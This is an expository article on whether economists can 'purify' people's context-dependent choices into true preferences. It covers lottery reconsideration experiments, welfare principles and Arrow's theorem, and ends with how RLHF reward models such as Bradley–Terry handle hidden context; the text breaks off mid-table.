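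| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time the same two lotteries appear | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore unchosen options | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore outcomes that both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference after mixing both lotteries with a third | 34% | 16% | 47% |
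| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize, however high | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that people themselves regard as mistakes. This is partly convincing for the lotteries above. Most people who had let White influence their choices agreed that it should not have. But they could satisfy the rule by taking either Black both times or Grey both times. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked the lotteries to provoke violations, so they did not study whether people became more or less cautious. A person can know that one of two choices was a mistake even if there is no fact about which one.

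Leaving a conflict in place also doesn't prove that someone meant to break the rule. The last rule in the table is the hardest to reject, because breaking it means accepting worse odds for nothing in return. People still left about half of those conflicts in place. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay a dollar to make their own choice instead of following a rule. They left 33 percent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at the last.

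### What the opposite rules reveal

The opposite rules also help show how much of the revision comes from a general wish to follow rules. When people broke an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time. They were much more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rules.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data one rule at a time, allowing for the fact that a single person could account for many of the conflicts. They found a clear difference between a standard rule and its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and ignoring unchosen options. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed that people revise their choices more readily to satisfy the second rule than its opposite, though the effect was smaller.

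There was too little evidence to tell for some of the other rules. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the rule about making the same choice every time, so even a large difference might not have shown up. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to spot violations of rules that involve mixing lotteries.

The evidence about mixing is better because Nielsen and Rehbeck ran their own online experiment on that rule with 500 people. The results give reason to doubt that revisions correct errors. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent too. Following the opposite rule would mean reversing one's preference between two lotteries whenever someone mixed in a third. Hardly anyone can truly prefer that, so at least some of these people were probably deferring to a rule or had misunderstood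 it.

The same experiment included a test of whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the mixing rule as to drop the rule (36 against 17 percent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 against 30 percent). If better reasoning alone explained revisions in favour of the rule, the high scorers should have made more of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that these are only correlations, and that people may also use a rule to help with choices they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, so this person probably did not start with a clear preference and then fail to follow it.

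### Standing by the violation

People may have good reasons for declining a rule. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had hidden these reasons. Presenting the standard rules alongside absurd opposites may have made them look better than they would have on their own. The design also displayed the lotteries in a way that gave no hint of why someone might break a rule.

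One such reason is regret. Suppose the same random draw determines what each of three lotteries pays:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| M | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| N | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A man who hates to miss out might choose M over L, because with L he could get €5 when he might have had €14. He might choose N over M, to avoid getting €3 when he could have had €9. But he might choose L over N, because with N he could get €9 when he might have had €24. His choices form a cycle, though he knows the odds and has a reason for each choice. By Broome's test, they are inconsistent only if it is unreasonable to care about what one has missed.

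Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules, called each rule a "choice assistant", and let everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. At the start, an average of 61 percent of people accepted each rule.

The researchers called a violation a mistake if, in the end, the person accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two groups, and 70 percent of those were intentional. Most of the other cases involved no violation, and the rest were hard to interpret.

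This looks like the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had declined a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule:

| Rule | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only people who first accepted the rule |
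|---|---|---|
| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat lotteries with the same odds and prizes alike | 75% | 45% |
| Ignore outcomes that both lotteries share | 91% | 63% |

The Allais choices break the last rule. Even among people who had first accepted it, more of the clear violations were intentional than mistaken, though the numbers were small. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, there were only 22 conflicts between this rule and people's choices. People changed their choices in 55 percent of them, and nobody dropped the rule outright.

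"Intentional" may be too strong. Someone who declined a rule, broke it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as an intentional violator, even if they never understood the rule. In nearly 90 percent of all cases, people kept their original view of the rule. Herweg and colleagues point out that people changed their view in 29 percent of the intentional cases and only 3 percent of the mistakes, so some people did reject a rule after seeing what it would require. In the other 71 percent of intentional cases, the experiment cannot distinguish people who were convinced of their view from those who were indifferent.

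The reconsideration experiments suggest that error is a good explanation for some inconsistencies. Many people agree that a decoy should not sway them, and few defend a choice that gives them worse odds. Error is a poorer explanation for the Allais choices, which purification programmes most often try to correct. People revise these choices in both directions, and their answers depend on which arguments they hear and how the experimenter presents the rule.

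### Lotteries without the risk

People might stand by the Allais choices because they like certainty, or because they cannot easily work out what a gamble is worth. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea published a test of these explanations in which people valued sums that involve the same arithmetic as gambles but no risk.

Oprea asked people to value lotteries described as sets of 100 boxes, for example with $25 in ten boxes and nothing in the rest. An ordinary lottery paid the contents of one box picked at random. A riskless version paid the average of all the boxes, in this case $2.50 for certain. Participants tended to value both versions too highly when few boxes held money and too little when most did. In prospect theory, this pattern comes from distorted probabilities, but the riskless version involves no probabilities. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty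 of combining the numbers rather than from attitudes to risk.

If he is right, an economist has a good reason to correct these valuations, because the riskless version has a correct value. Someone who would pay $5 for a certain $2.50 has made a mistake by any standard.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and co-authors objected that many participants had misunderstood the task, since most had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. Among participants who made no errors, the usual pattern appeared for lotteries but largely disappeared for the riskless versions. Someone who thinks the riskless version pays out one random box is valuing a lottery, so their answer doesn't show how people value money without risk.

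If people misunderstood a task because it was complicated, the experiment is evidence that unfamiliar instructions confuse them, but that doesn't establish that the same difficulty explains how they value ordinary lotteries. The people who understood both tasks are more informative. If they value the riskless versions of the lotteries correctly and still overvalue long shots, their arithmetic is sound, and an economist who wants to correct their choices needs other evidence that they are mistaken.

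### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The form of a question can produce inconsistent answers, and so can complicated arithmetic. Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* describes three experiments in which people chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

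Suppose Nina can choose between a 75 percent chance of $10 and a 10 percent chance of $100. She chooses the first. But when asked what each bet is worth to her, she says $7 for the first and $11 for the second. Since she prefers more money to less, she prefers the second bet to $9, and $9 to the first bet. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the second bet to the first, but she chose the first.

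Slovic and Lichtenstein explain such reversals by how people process information. Someone naming a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it for the odds. If Nina starts at $100 and does not adjust far enough, her price for the second bet will be too high. This suggests that the price is the mistake, but only if there is a lower figure she would have reached by adjusting properly. Her choice may be just as lopsided if she made it by looking mainly at the odds.

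Economists at first suspected that careless experiments caused the reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate them by paying people according to their answers and ruling out other explanations, but the reversals persisted. This shows that having money at stake is not enough to prevent them. It does not refute Plott's later hypothesis that people discover their preferences through practice, because participants had little practice with such bets.

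### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In all these experiments, researchers look for conflicts between a person's answers, but answers that agree with one another can still depend on an irrelevant detail. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated this with 55 business students in a 2003 paper. They showed the students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a computer trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, students first said whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then named the most they would pay.

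Students with high numbers offered much more. For the keyboard, the fifth with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one, and the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and co-authors called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". Later researchers often found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so these differences may be unusually large.

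Psychologists describe preferences like these as *constructed*, meaning that people work them out when asked, using whatever is on their minds, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. The students seem to have constructed only part of their answers. They agreed that the keyboard was better than the trackball whatever their social security number, so that preference may well have existed beforehand. On this reading, they had no settled idea of how much money a keyboard was worth to them. On another reading, each student did have a settled price, and the number pulled their answer away from it. The data fit both readings, since each student had only one social security number.

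Consider two students with the same tastes but different numbers:

| Student | Last two digits | Keyboard | Trackball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 88 | $50 | $28 |
| Sam | 12 | $17 | $10 |

The prices are invented, but they follow the pattern Ariely and co-authors found. Priya and Sam both prefer the keyboard, and neither has broken any rule of consistent choice. If a researcher showed Priya her own answers and invited her to reconsider, she would have no conflict to resolve. She would see a problem only if she learned how she would have answered if she had been given Sam's number.

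Even then, she could become consistent by settling on any price from $17 to $50 and using it from then on. An observer who met her afterwards would find that she valued the keyboard the same in every context, and might think she always had. To show that she had uncovered an existing preference, a researcher would need evidence that she would have reached the same price from a different starting point. Experiments that count how many people become consistent do not provide that evidence.

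## Decide what to do where choices still depend on context

Suppose the cafeteria director has done all she can to find out whether Joe prefers cake or fruit. He has seen both dishes, knows what is in them and has reconsidered his earlier choices, but he still takes whichever is in front. She has to put one of them in front tomorrow, so she needs a way to decide that doesn't depend on Joe having a ranking.

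### Following choices or keeping one ranking

Economists who use people's choices to judge what is good for them rely on principles they seldom spell out. To state these principles, let *x* Cₛ *y* mean that a person chooses *x* over *y* in context *s*, and let *x* ≻ₛ *y* mean that *x* is better for that person in context *s*. For simplicity, assume that the person always chooses one of the two options and that one is always better.

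| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for a person only if they choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they choose it in every context | *x* ≻ₛ *y* only if *x* Cₜ *y* for some *t*; *x* ≻ₛ *y* if *x* Cₜ *y* for every *t* |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for a person is the same in every context | ≻ₛ = ≻ₜ for every *s* and *t* |
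| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever a person chooses is better for them | ≻ₛ = Cₛ for every *s* |

If Joe took cake in every context, all three principles would be compatible. Cake would be better for him by normative individualism, and that ranking would be the same in every context and match his choices. Traditional welfare economics assumes that people choose this consistently, so economists did not have to decide which principle mattered most.

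But Joe takes cake when cake is in front (context 1) and fruit when fruit is in front (context 2). Consumer sovereignty then implies

cake ≻₁ fruit and fruit ≻₂ cake,

which contradicts normative context-independence. If the director insists on one ranking for both contexts, it must conflict with his choice in one of them, which contradicts consumer sovereignty.

Normative individualism doesn't help her choose a display, because Joe chooses cake in one and fruit in the other. It allows her to say that cake is always better for him, that fruit is always better, that each is better when it is in front, and even that each is better when it is behind the other. She could keep a single ranking, but then she has to call some of his choices mistakes without evidence that they are. Following all his choices gives her no reason to favour either display.

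### Letting the contexts vote

Societies often settle disagreements among citizens by voting. The director could similarly treat each context as a voter and rank the options by majority.

Consider again the woman choosing between flats C, D and E. Thoma suggests that an annoying commute, or pictures of nature on an estate agent's walls, might sway someone's choice of flat. Suppose the woman ranks the flats by commute after a bad journey, by distance from nature when she sees the pictures, and by size when she is in her cramped present home:

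| Context | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a bad journey | D | C | E |
| Among the pictures | C | E | D |
| In her cramped home | E | D | C |

She has a complete and transitive ranking in each context, but majority voting across the contexts produces the same cycle as before: D beats C, E beats D and C beats E. Whichever flat she takes, there is another that she prefers in two of the three contexts.

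In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can combine the voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks *x* above *y*, the rule does too.
- How the rule ranks *x* and *y* depends only on how the voters rank those two options.
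- No single voter always gets their way.

The same proof applies to one person if contexts take the place of voters. Majority voting fails because it doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. Another rule gives each flat two points for every context where it ranks first and one point for every context where it ranks second. Here all three flats tie with three points each. But if a new bus route made E's commute shorter than C's, though still longer than D's, C would lose a point to E. D would then rank above C, even though the woman's comparison of C and D hadn't changed in any context. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids these problems by leaving all three flats unranked.

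The theorem shows that no rule works for every pattern of choices, but many rules work well when a person's choices mostly agree across contexts. It doesn't apply to Joe's choice between two dishes, since a cycle needs at least three options.

Its last condition is less compelling for contexts than for citizens. A rule that always follows one citizen is unfair to the others, but the woman treats nobody unfairly if she trusts her judgement on a calm evening over her judgement after a bad journey, and she only needs a reason to do so.

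Contexts are also harder to count than citizens. If we split "after a bad journey" into "after a late train" and "after a crowded train", the woman's attitudes stay the same, but the commute now gets two votes out of four. D then beats C by three to one and ties with E, so no flat beats D.

### A consistent model that may not be the person's own

Infante and colleagues suggested that the doctor with an unconscious patient use regularisation. She would fit a consistent model to the patient's conflicting answers without claiming that the model describes what he really prefers.

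They compare this to building an economic model of where unemployed people live and where the jobs are. The model gives each job seeker one home, but some people have two homes and others have none. A researcher has to assign these people addresses somewhat arbitrarily, and nobody would say that she had discovered homes they didn't know they had. Similarly, the doctor could no longer claim to be correcting her patient's errors.

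More than one consistent model may fit the patient's answers, and the choice between them can affect the treatment. In the earlier example, living with back pain had a utility of 0.9 before the correction for loss aversion and 0.8 after it. Under the first model, the doctor should operate if the risk of death is below 10 percent, and under the second, if it is below 20 percent. At a risk of 5 or 25 percent, the treatment is the same under both models. Between 10 and 20 percent it differs, and the doctor needs a reason beyond the patient's answers to choose one model over the other.

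Thoma warns that economists tend to fill such gaps in people's rankings with their own values. She notes that advocates of nudging often assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and that corrections based on prospect theory impose a neutral attitude to risk. There may be good reasons for either policy, but she thinks economists who adopt one should admit that they are no longer just following people's own interests. They should make these judgements openly and under democratic control, or else leave the gaps unfilled.

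For example, suppose Joe's aims imply only that his weight on health is between 0.3 and 0.6. The director could use 0.5 because his illnesses would also burden other people. By the earlier scores, fruit would then be worth 6 and cake 5.5, so she would put the fruit in front. This wouldn't conflict with Joe's aims, but she couldn't claim that he prefers fruit.

Thoma also points out that intervening has a downside, because it interferes at least slightly with people's autonomy. If someone switches between two flats, loses nothing by switching, and has no settled preference for either, making them stick to one doesn't serve their interests.

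### Finding the source of the context effect

The director has to know that there is a gap before filling it. In *Permissible preference purification* (2023), the philosopher Måns Abrahamson argues that economists can accept the critique of the inner rational agent without giving up on true preferences altogether. He argues that they need to find the source of each context-dependent choice, because the source determines whether they may correct the choice. He thinks the source can sometimes support a decisive judgement about what is better for the person.

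This would let the director treat Ana and Joe differently, even if her sales records for them look the same. She can disregard Ana's choice of cake, because the tall stand hid the fruit, but she has no such reason to disregard Joe's.

But it can be hard to find the source, and people may still disagree about what it implies. Hunger explains why many of Read and van Leeuwen's office workers ordered chocolate for the following week. Some people would say that hunger distorted their preferences, and others that it reminded them how much they like chocolate. Even when the source is clear, as in Joe's case, the director may learn from it only that she shouldn't call his choice a mistake.

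In health economics, Abrahamson discusses how researchers might correct people's answers after collecting them, such as by removing inconsistent choices, or by estimating a model of the choices and replacing a problematic number in it with an ideal one. He expects such corrections to make estimates of the value of health care more reliable, but not to resolve every doubt about people's stated preferences.

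### Comparing one's own contexts

The director could also leave the judgement to Joe but help him make it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, imagine someone who often has lunch at a restaurant that serves oversized desserts. He enjoys them, but they make him sleepy in the afternoon. Whether he orders one depends on his mood, what his colleagues order and whether the chef has put a dessert near his table.

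They want him to judge what is best for him by considering the choice from several of his own perspectives. They reject two other standards, his impulse at the table and an economist's theory of what he would choose if he were perfectly rational. In the afternoon he wants to work, so he can object to a lunch that leaves him sleepy. At lunch he can object to a rule that spoils every meal for the sake of work. If he weighs both objections before he orders, he can take responsibility for the result, and neither objection has much force afterwards.

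To judge policies, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a criterion of self-determination. Let *M* be the set of features that influence a person's choice and *K* the set of features that the person knows about. *M* \ *K* then contains the influences that the person doesn't know about. One situation is better than another if

*M* \ *K* ⊂ *M*′ \ *K*′,

which means that the person's unknown influences in the first situation are only some of those in the second.

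Suppose the size of a cake and its position on the buffet both influence the diner, but he knows only about its size. If the restaurant tells him that people tend to take whatever is in front, he has no unknown influences left, so his situation improves. He may then take the cake, skip it or knowingly choose based on its position. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would accept any of these, because they want economists to tell people what influences them instead of using that knowledge to steer them. They cite a retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues as a direct application of their approach. In it, students could reconsider choices they had made under different descriptions.

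The criterion doesn't require anyone to decide which features should matter to the diner, but it does depend on what counts as "known". Joe can see that the cake is in front without realising that this affects his choice, so we should count the position as known only if he also knows about its effect.

The criterion often can't compare two policies. One health campaign might warn people about the addictive power of added sugar, and another about the effects of marketing. Each leaves people unaware of an influence that the other explains, so neither set of unknown influences contains the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest giving priority to the influence that has the larger effect on behaviour, but researchers would have to measure those effects.

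They also accept the implication that it is better for someone to smoke or overeat while fully aware of the reasons, and content with them, than to live much more healthily without knowing why. Many people would reject this, and someone who cares mainly about welfare would probably choose the healthier life.

Comparing perspectives may not permanently settle the diner's choice either. He may reach a different conclusion if he compares them with a dessert in sight than if he compares them at his desk. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the outcome will probably depend on context too. Their proposal protects him from influences he doesn't know about, but his ranking may still change.

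A related principle, *consumer autonomy*, weakens consumer sovereignty. It allows us to treat a choice as showing what is better for a person only if the person knows about every irrelevant feature that influenced it. If *R* is the set of features that are relevant to how good the options are for the person, this requires

*M* \ *R* ⊆ *K*.

For a choice to stand, the person must know what influences it, but that isn't enough. A smoker may know exactly which cues make him light a cigarette and still wish they didn't. A further condition, authenticity, rules out his choice because it requires the person to accept the influence. Joe's choice of cake can stand if he knows that the display sways him and doesn't mind. Unlike the self-determination criterion, this principle requires someone to decide which features are relevant.

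### Choices in the laboratory

The economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross would give the choices people make in the laboratory more authority than those they make elsewhere. They estimate a person's attitude to risk from simple choices between gambles, then use the estimate to judge the person's choices of insurance or investments.

Suppose a woman's choices in the laboratory imply that insurance against a 10 percent chance of losing $500 is worth $60 to her. The method then counts turning it down at $55 as a loss of $5 and buying it at $70 as a loss of $10.

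Harrison and Ross follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating preferences as descriptions that help us make sense of what people do, and they don't claim to have found a ranking hidden in a person's mind. They also imagine the economist as a consultant whose client has agreed to delegate the decision, which makes the method more respectful than a nudge the person didn't ask for.

The method gives definite answers, and economists can state in advance how they will identify errors. The argument for relying on laboratory choices is that a laboratory has fewer distractions than an insurance office. But Slovic and Lichtenstein's participants chose one bet and put a higher price on the other in experiments, so a laboratory doesn't remove every effect of context. The woman may also have good reasons to treat insuring her home differently from a small gamble. And the method works only if a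 person's laboratory choices form an orderly ranking, though they don't have to follow expected utility theory.

### Measuring experience

Economists who put welfare ahead of choice, as Sunstein does, could try to measure how well people's lives go. Kahneman proposed recording how good or bad people feel from moment to moment and adding up the results over time. He called this *experienced utility*, in contrast to the weight people give an option when they choose.

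Suppose Joe rates his feelings every half hour after lunch, from −10 to 10:

| Lunch | First rating | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Fruit | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

By this measure, fruit is better for him today, whatever he chooses. The method also allows the best option to vary with context. A person might get more pleasure from ice cream than from a doughnut in summer, but less in winter.

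But someone has to decide that the total is what matters, because the ratings alone can't show that. Joe may remember the cake as the best part of his week and forget that it made him drowsy. Kahneman at first gave priority to the record of each moment. He thought governments should make good experiences more frequent even if people did not describe themselves as happier. He later argued that people's satisfaction with the lives they remember may matter more.

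Experienced utility can also conflict with normative individualism. A mountaineer might choose a cold, frightening climb over a day at home in every context, even though she feels worse on the mountain. Her total experienced utility would be higher at home, but normative individualism implies that the climb is better for her because she always chooses it. An economist who relies on the total would have to overrule her choice in every context.

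### Protecting opportunities

Sugden proposes that economists ask what opportunities people have instead of trying to work out which option is best for each person. He addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a government that wants to maximise their welfare.

He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 70 you will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care, help your children buy a home or leave money to stray dogs. You can still see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal, because it will let you do more. A financial adviser can recommend it without judging what should matter in your life.

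In the same way, a person has more opportunity if they can choose everything they could before and something else. This is true even if their choices depend on context. A cafeteria that sells cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit. But his opportunities are the same whichever dish is in front, as long as he can easily reach both, so the director can't use this criterion to decide how to arrange them.

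Markets complicate this, because what one person can buy depends on what other people will sell. Sugden therefore also considers what groups of people can achieve by trading with one another. If two regions that could not trade with each other open their borders, people gain opportunities to trade across the border. But cake may become more expensive where it used to be cheap, which leaves some residents with fewer options. Sugden accepts that markets cannot be fair in the sense of protecting everyone from such losses.

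Sugden's approach does allow some regulation to correct people's errors, provided those people recognise them as errors. Most people would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, and they might want a regulator to make companies display the most important terms prominently. But Sugden would not use the same argument for rules that make car manufacturers produce more efficient cars, unless buyers agreed that they give fuel costs too little attention.

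Addiction makes it harder to accept that more opportunity is always better. A smoker who is trying to quit may want fewer shops to sell cigarettes. Sugden concedes that he wrote little in *The Community of Advantage* about people who recognise their self-control problems, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. He accepts that such people might want to limit their future options.

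Marketing raises a different problem, because counting the available options doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary display. A baker who puts her best cakes in the window is hardly manipulating anyone, but a supermarket that scents the air to change its customers' moods may be, even if it sells the same goods at the same prices. A rule against hidden influences might distinguish the two, but it would move Sugden's proposal closer to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's.

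The same person can also want conflicting opportunities. In Sugden's example, residents of a small town might vote to protect their traditional shops and still drive to a new hypermarket for its low prices. He says his advice is for people as participants in markets, and he doesn't claim that their wants as shoppers have more authority than their wants as voters. A council deciding whether to let the hypermarket open would still have to choose which wants to follow.

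## Judge an AI system that learns values from people's choices

The cafeteria director could see which dish was in front when Joe chose, but companies that train chatbots learn from the choices of many strangers, usually without a record of what influenced each choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that engineers typically take a system's goal as given and ask how to achieve it, while economists try to estimate people's goals from data. Engineers who learn the goal from people's choices also face the economists' problem.

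### One score for each answer

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From these comparisons, a program learns a reward function, which scores answers. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it.

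Most of these programs use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer *a* a score *u*(*a*) and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, it is about 73 percent, and if *a* scores 2 points more, about 88 percent. The program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

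The model gives each answer a single fixed score and treats all variation in people's choices as noise, which is more common when two scores are close. If people choose A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C about 69 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle like the one among the three flats.

### One person in two contexts

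Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what a program learns from people's choices when those choices depend on something missing from its data. They call this *hidden context*, which might be who is choosing, the day, or how someone understood the instructions. They wrote mainly about combining many people's choices, but their result also covers one person whose choices depend on context.

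Suppose Leila compares a short answer (A), a medium one (B) and a long one (C). She makes 60 percent of her comparisons in a hurry at work, where she ranks them A, B, C. She makes the other 40 percent at home, where she ranks them B, C, A. The program sees only how often each answer wins:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
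| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Leila chooses A over each of the others 60 percent of the time, yet the program gives B the highest score. With A's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that Leila will choose B over A 58 percent of the time, but she does so only 40 percent of the time. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

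Raising B's score makes B's wins more likely under the model and its losses less likely. The model fits best when these effects balance, which happens when B's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The same is true of A and C. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted total, the scores must rank the answers by their actual totals. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any number of options and contexts, provided that each pair comes up equally often and the program can give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo. The application to hidden context was new in 2023.

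Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the points rule for the flats, which voting theorists call the Borda count, so it has the same weakness. The order of A and B depends on whether the developer also asked about C. If Leila had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and adding these near-copies to the comparisons can also change the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

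A small change in how developers prepare the data can also change the result. Many developers record only the majority's choice from each pair of answers. A would then win both of its comparisons and come first. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training formulas that follow other voting rules. None of these methods uses any new information about what Leila wants.

Ranking B first may not be a mistake, since B is never Leila's last choice and the Borda count tends to favour options that are widely acceptable. Whether B is better for her on average depends on how much she cares in each context. She would make the same choices in both of the following cases. If at work she values A at 10, B at 2 and C at 0, and at home she values B at 3, C at 2 and A at 1, then on average A is worth 6.4 to her and B only 2.4. If instead she values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1 at work, and B at 10, C at 2 and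 A at 0 at home, then B is worth 5.2 and A only 1.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so it learns to leave the grant out, although the information matters greatly to the few who need it. The learned ranking matches the average values when hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But being in a hurry makes short answers better and long ones worse for Leila, so her contexts don't meet that condition.

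Leila may not need one ranking. By Broome's test, a short answer at work is a different option from a short answer at home if being in a hurry is a good reason to want brevity. A chatbot that could detect where she was could give her A at work and B at home.

### Noise, disagreement or no preference

A developer can try to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on pairs of answers. People had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the program had no information about which standard applied to a pair. In one version of their method, the answers' visible features explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the combined data.

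They also tested requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward function trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these requests. One that learned a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range, did so for 13 percent. It identified the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary one. Using the low end makes sense when a high score might come from ignoring harm. But it would also penalize an unusual answer that a few people love and most dislike.

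A wide range of scores shows that people's choices vary for some unseen reason, but the reason could be that people have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices reveal little about the reason. Suppose a crowd splits evenly between cake and fruit. Everyone might be choosing at random, or half might always want cake and the other half fruit, or nobody might have a preference and the form might have forced them to pick. All three crowds produce the same data, so no test can tell them apart.

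Two changes to the form would help. If the developer asks the same people again, those with firm preferences will repeat their answers and the others often will not. Let τ measure how much people differ from one another in a lasting way, where for an evenly split crowd 0 means not at all and 1 means that it consists of two firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

τ / 2 = (how often two people disagree) − (how often one person gives two different answers).

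If two people disagree half the time and one person's answers differ from each other 20 percent of the time, τ is 0.6. The other change is to let people decline to choose, which shows how many have no preference. The developer needs both changes to tell all three crowds apart.

The proof assumes that whatever is stable about a person stays the same between the two questions. If cake was in front both times, Joe would choose it twice and look like a firm cake-lover. He would seem to choose at random if the display changed in between. The developer has to vary the display deliberately and record it to find out that Joe follows it. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

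Some researchers would keep conflicting choices without forcing them into a ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the basic information in comparison data as the probability of each choice from each pair, which exists whether or not any scores fit. A method called Nash learning from human feedback uses these probabilities directly to look for a mixture of answers that does at least as well as any other mixture in head-to-head comparisons. It would give each flat a one-in-three chance for the woman comparing flats, and would always choose A for Leila. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but we still wouldn't learn which flat the woman prefers.

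### Learning what one person wants

If people differ, developers could learn a separate reward function for each person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the ranking based on everyone's choices. With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation averaged only 0.04 and was close to zero or negative for 57 percent of users. With Elo ratings, it averaged 0.43. Users clearly differ, but the two scoring methods give such different results that it is hard to tell by how much.

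*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a way to infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. The method assumes that each person has one fixed score for each answer to a given question, so it would capture how Leila's preferences differ from other people's, but not how her own preferences differ between work and home.

Language models could also infer preferences by reading a list of someone's past choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compares this with a method that takes a language model's initial guess about a person and updates it statistically after each choice. Giving the choices to the language model never did significantly better. On four datasets it fell further behind as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points of accuracy. Statistical models that started from what a whole population had chosen did better than both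 methods. These tests measure how well a method predicts choices, and a program could predict all of Clara's by learning that she takes whatever is in front, without learning what she prefers.

It is also important to know whether a model can tell when a preference applies. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight language models a user's stated preference and the same request in two situations. The preference should have guided the answer in one situation and not in the other. There were 1,227 such pairs. In one test the models picked from four replies, and in the other they wrote their own:

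| Model | Picked suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable replies in both | Used the preference in both when writing |
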